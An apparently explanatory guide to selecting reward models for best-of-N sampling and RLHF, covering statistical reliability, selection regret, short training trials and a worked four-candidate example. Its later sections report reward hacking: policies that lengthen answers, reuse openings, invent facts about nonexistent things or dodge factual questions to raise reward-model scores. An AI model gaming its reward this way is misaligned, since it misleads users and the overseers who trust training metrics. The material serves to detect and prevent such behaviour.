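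The comparison appears to cover seven reward models and a single policy, Qwen3-8B. The 95% intervals are 0.68 to 0.99 for the new measure and −0.53 to 0.88 for accuracy. Much of the contrast comes from one model, RRM-32B, which was about as accurate as Qwen3-14B but trained a policy that collapsed. Without RRM-32B, the published scores give 0.90 for the new measure and 0.81 for accuracy. Two of the remaining six models had also been trained on rewards for matching reference reasons. The new measure flagged RRM-32B, whose reasons were wrong for 59% of its correct verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Those figures support using the measure to screen out bad judges more than to rank good ones.

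*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how many of a human annotator's specific reasons a judge identifies independently. In one example, people rejected an advertisement partly because it exceeded a 100-character limit. OpenAI's o3 identified this violation, while o3-mini made the same choice based on formatting and emoji. Across 19 language models, the measure separated judges with similar accuracy.

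*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports one RLHF comparison, between two reward models. One had also learned from human reasons, and the policy trained with it scored 69.1 on creative writing, compared with 62.0 for the other policy. On hard prompts, the scores were 21.2 and 19.1, with overlapping intervals. The reward model that had learned from reasons was also more accurate on both benchmarks tested, so choosing by accuracy would have led to the same choice.

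Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, measure robustness by how much a reward model's confidence falls when prompts or responses are edited. Confidence is the Bradley-Terry probability the model gives to the preferred response. They test ten kinds of edit, such as adding typing errors or translating the text, and divide the average fall in confidence by the standard deviation of the changes in confidence. An average fall of 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20 gives an effect of 0.25. To test whether a fall could be due to chance, they repeatedly flip the signs of the individual changes in confidence at random and count how often the effect is at least as large as the one observed. They also correct for running ten tests. Without that correction, a sound reward model would fail at least one test about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. On chat items, 22 of 26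 reward models had at least one significant fall.

*Reward Auditor* reports a Spearman correlation of −0.88 between this risk and PPO results, but two design choices make the figure hard to use. Zang and colleagues selected five low-risk and five high-risk models, and leaving out medium-risk models inflates a correlation. By the range-restriction formula, widening the spread of risk by half would raise a correlation from 0.60 to 0.75. For each reward model, they also compared a policy trained on altered text with one trained on clean text, so a reward model that trained equally poor policies both times would look good. The audit can identify which changes make a candidate less reliable, but it hasn't been shown to pick the reward model that trains the best policy.

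### Running short training trials

Each full PPO run by Malik and colleagues took 768 GPU-hours. Testing three finalist reward models with three random seeds each, in runs a quarter as long, would take about 1,700 GPU-hours in total. A smaller policy, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter model Ma and colleagues used, would take less compute, but the best reward model can change with the policy.

In the forecasting experiments, the spread of scores differed between the altered models by a factor of up to 1.56. With RLOO, a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate, so the team should match the models' average spread within prompts before the trials. Otherwise, the trials will partly compare learning rates.

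A trial can also be too short. In the same experiments, the order of the altered models after 25 steps had largely reversed by step 200. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports another late reversal, among policies trained to write stories and rated by a 32-billion-parameter judge. A policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, by which point the one trained with an off-the-shelf judge had reached 542. The team should track gold reward throughout and decide beforehand whether to compare final policies or the best checkpoints.

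Raychev and colleagues also found that an earlier checkpoint of a judge, with 79.2% accuracy, trained a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. Earlier checkpoints of a team's own reward model are therefore worth including among the finalists. In seven of eight matched comparisons, judges that gave only a verdict trained policies with higher peak ratings than more accurate judges that reasoned first. But the 32-billion-parameter judge also gave only verdicts, and another judge preferred the verdict-only side in just 42 of 80 pairs of stories. At least one judge of the final policies should have had no part in training or selection.

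Repeating the trials matters because a reward model can fail in some runs but not others. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that coding models start to exploit their reward at substantially different points in repeated runs. If a reward model ruined 30% of runs, three trials would still all go well 34% of the time.

### Noisy outcomes and selection regret

Differences between seeds also lower the correlation between a test and the training results. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measurement that would persist if the team repeated it. The effect of low reliability, which psychometricians call attenuation, is:

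observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the finalists' true gains have a standard deviation of 1 point, and reruns of the same reward model also have a standard deviation of 1 point. With one run each, the outcome has a reliability of 0.5. If a perfectly reliable test has a true correlation of 0.80 with the gains, the observed correlation would be only 0.57. Averaging three runs raises the reliability to 0.75 and the observed correlation to 0.69.

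A team that uses one reward model should pay more attention to selection regret than to correlation. In this invented example, two tests rank five reward models:

| Reward model | Gain after training, in points | Rank on test 1 | Rank on test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Q | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| R | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| T | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Test 1 has a Spearman correlation of 0 with the gains but picks the best model, so its regret is zero. Test 2 has a correlation of 0.7 but picks R, which loses half the available gain. A single correct pick can be luck, so the team should repeat the selection on different random halves of the prompts and average the regret.

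Regret is measured in the same units as the outcome, so you can also use it to judge whether the choice of reward model is worth more work. In the study by Malik and colleagues, choosing the worst of the nine reward models that suited the policy would have lost only 1.2 points of a possible 6.6-point gain, even though the correlation of −0.26 looks alarming.

### An invented example with four candidates

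Suppose a team's policy gives acceptable answers to 50% of customers' questions. The team is considering best-of-64 and RLHF with RLOO, and it obtains these results:

| Measurement | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark score | 84 | 81 | 78 | 62 |
| Acceptable answers, best-of-4 | 58% | 59% | 57% | 53% |
| Acceptable answers, best-of-16 | 61% | 63% | 61% | 54% |
| Acceptable answers, best-of-64 | 57% | 66% | 63% | 52% |
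| Accuracy on the policy's own pairs | 71% | 73% | 70% | 58% |
| Average normalised reward variance | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Prompts with almost no spread in scores | 3% | 60% | 5% | 2% |
| Early change in acceptable answers, training trial | +4 points | +1 point | +3 points | not run |
| Final change in acceptable answers, training trial | −2 points | +2 points | +6 points | not run |
| Change in response length, training trial | +70% | +5% | +8% | not run |

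For best-of-64, the team should choose B. When the test is extended to 1,200 prompts, B and C get different verdicts on 15% of them, which gives B's 3-point lead over C a 95% interval of 0.8 to 5.2 points. Choosing A, the benchmark leader, would have given up 9 of the 16 points that B gains. With only four samples, A, B and C are too close to separate, and the team could take the cheapest to run.

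For RLHF, C is the better choice. The three runs with C gained 5, 6 and 7 points and the three with B gained 1, 2 and 3, so the 95% interval for C's advantage is 1.7 to 6.3 points. B orders responses well, which is all that best-of-64 needs, but on 60% of prompts its scores are so close together that RLOO learns little from them. Rescaling B's scores to match the average spread doesn't fix this, because the scores on those prompts are still much closer together than on the rest. GRPO divides by the spread on each prompt, so B might do better with it, but the team would need another trial to find out.

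A looks best early in the trial, then does worse than the starting policy as the responses grow longer. D has the highest variance but is wrong too often, so the team dropped it after the tests that needed fewer resources, which saved running a trial.

### Warning signs during use

A reward model that passes these tests can still fail later, so the team should keep labelling a small random sample of outputs. The following signs call for a closer look:

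| Warning sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| The reward model's score rises while gold reward stays flat | Compare the policy with its starting version on new prompts, using an independent judge |
| Responses grow longer or gain headers and lists | Compare answers of similar length and format |
| Many responses share an opening line | Read the 20 highest-scoring responses |
| Answers contain more precise details, or avoid more questions | Ask about invented people and products, and ask simple factual questions |
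| The reward model and an independent judge disagree more often | Label the responses on which they disagree |
| Chosen answers score higher than anything in the validation pool | Label a sample of them before relying on the scores |

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, found that 41 to 66% of the rise in the reward model's score during training had no matching rise in gold reward. One of their reward models rewarded confident details, and in 97 to 100% of tests, policies trained with it invented facts about things that don't exist. Another rewarded displays of diligence, and policies trained with it avoided 67 to 98% of factual questions. The two reward models had similar accuracy, so their benchmark scores didn't indicate which problem to expect.

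The usual training charts can fail to show such failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the score can rise and the KL divergence can stay within its limit while quality falls, so only a separate gold evaluation shows the decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, says that tracking length and formatting helps with known weaknesses but is not enough, because policies learn to exploit new ones. Good ratings can also be misleading. In experiments with story-writing policies by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the outputs in one highly rated set began with the same line.

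Where answers are easy to check, the team can monitor every sample. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) compares the reward with an answer key on all 25,600 samples in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the reward.

### When to retest

The team should repeat the sampling and scoring when it changes the base model, the system prompt, the kind of prompts or the budget. A larger N requires a new curve because the old one doesn't show what happens beyond the largest N tested.

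RLHF changes the policy, so it needs checks during the run. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that even unlimited preference data wouldn't guarantee the best policy, because a reward model fitted to the starting policy's responses can be wrong about a later policy's responses. Wang and colleagues' forecasts also went out of date. When they recomputed the covariance after 400 steps of training with a reward model that valued formatting less, the incentive to remove formatting had doubled under a strong KL penalty and reversed under a weaker one.

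That check needed only 3,200 new responses, 16 for each of 200 prompts, and no human labels. If the forecast has changed, the team should label the highest-scoring new responses before continuing the run. If the team switches to a new base model, it should also run new training trials.
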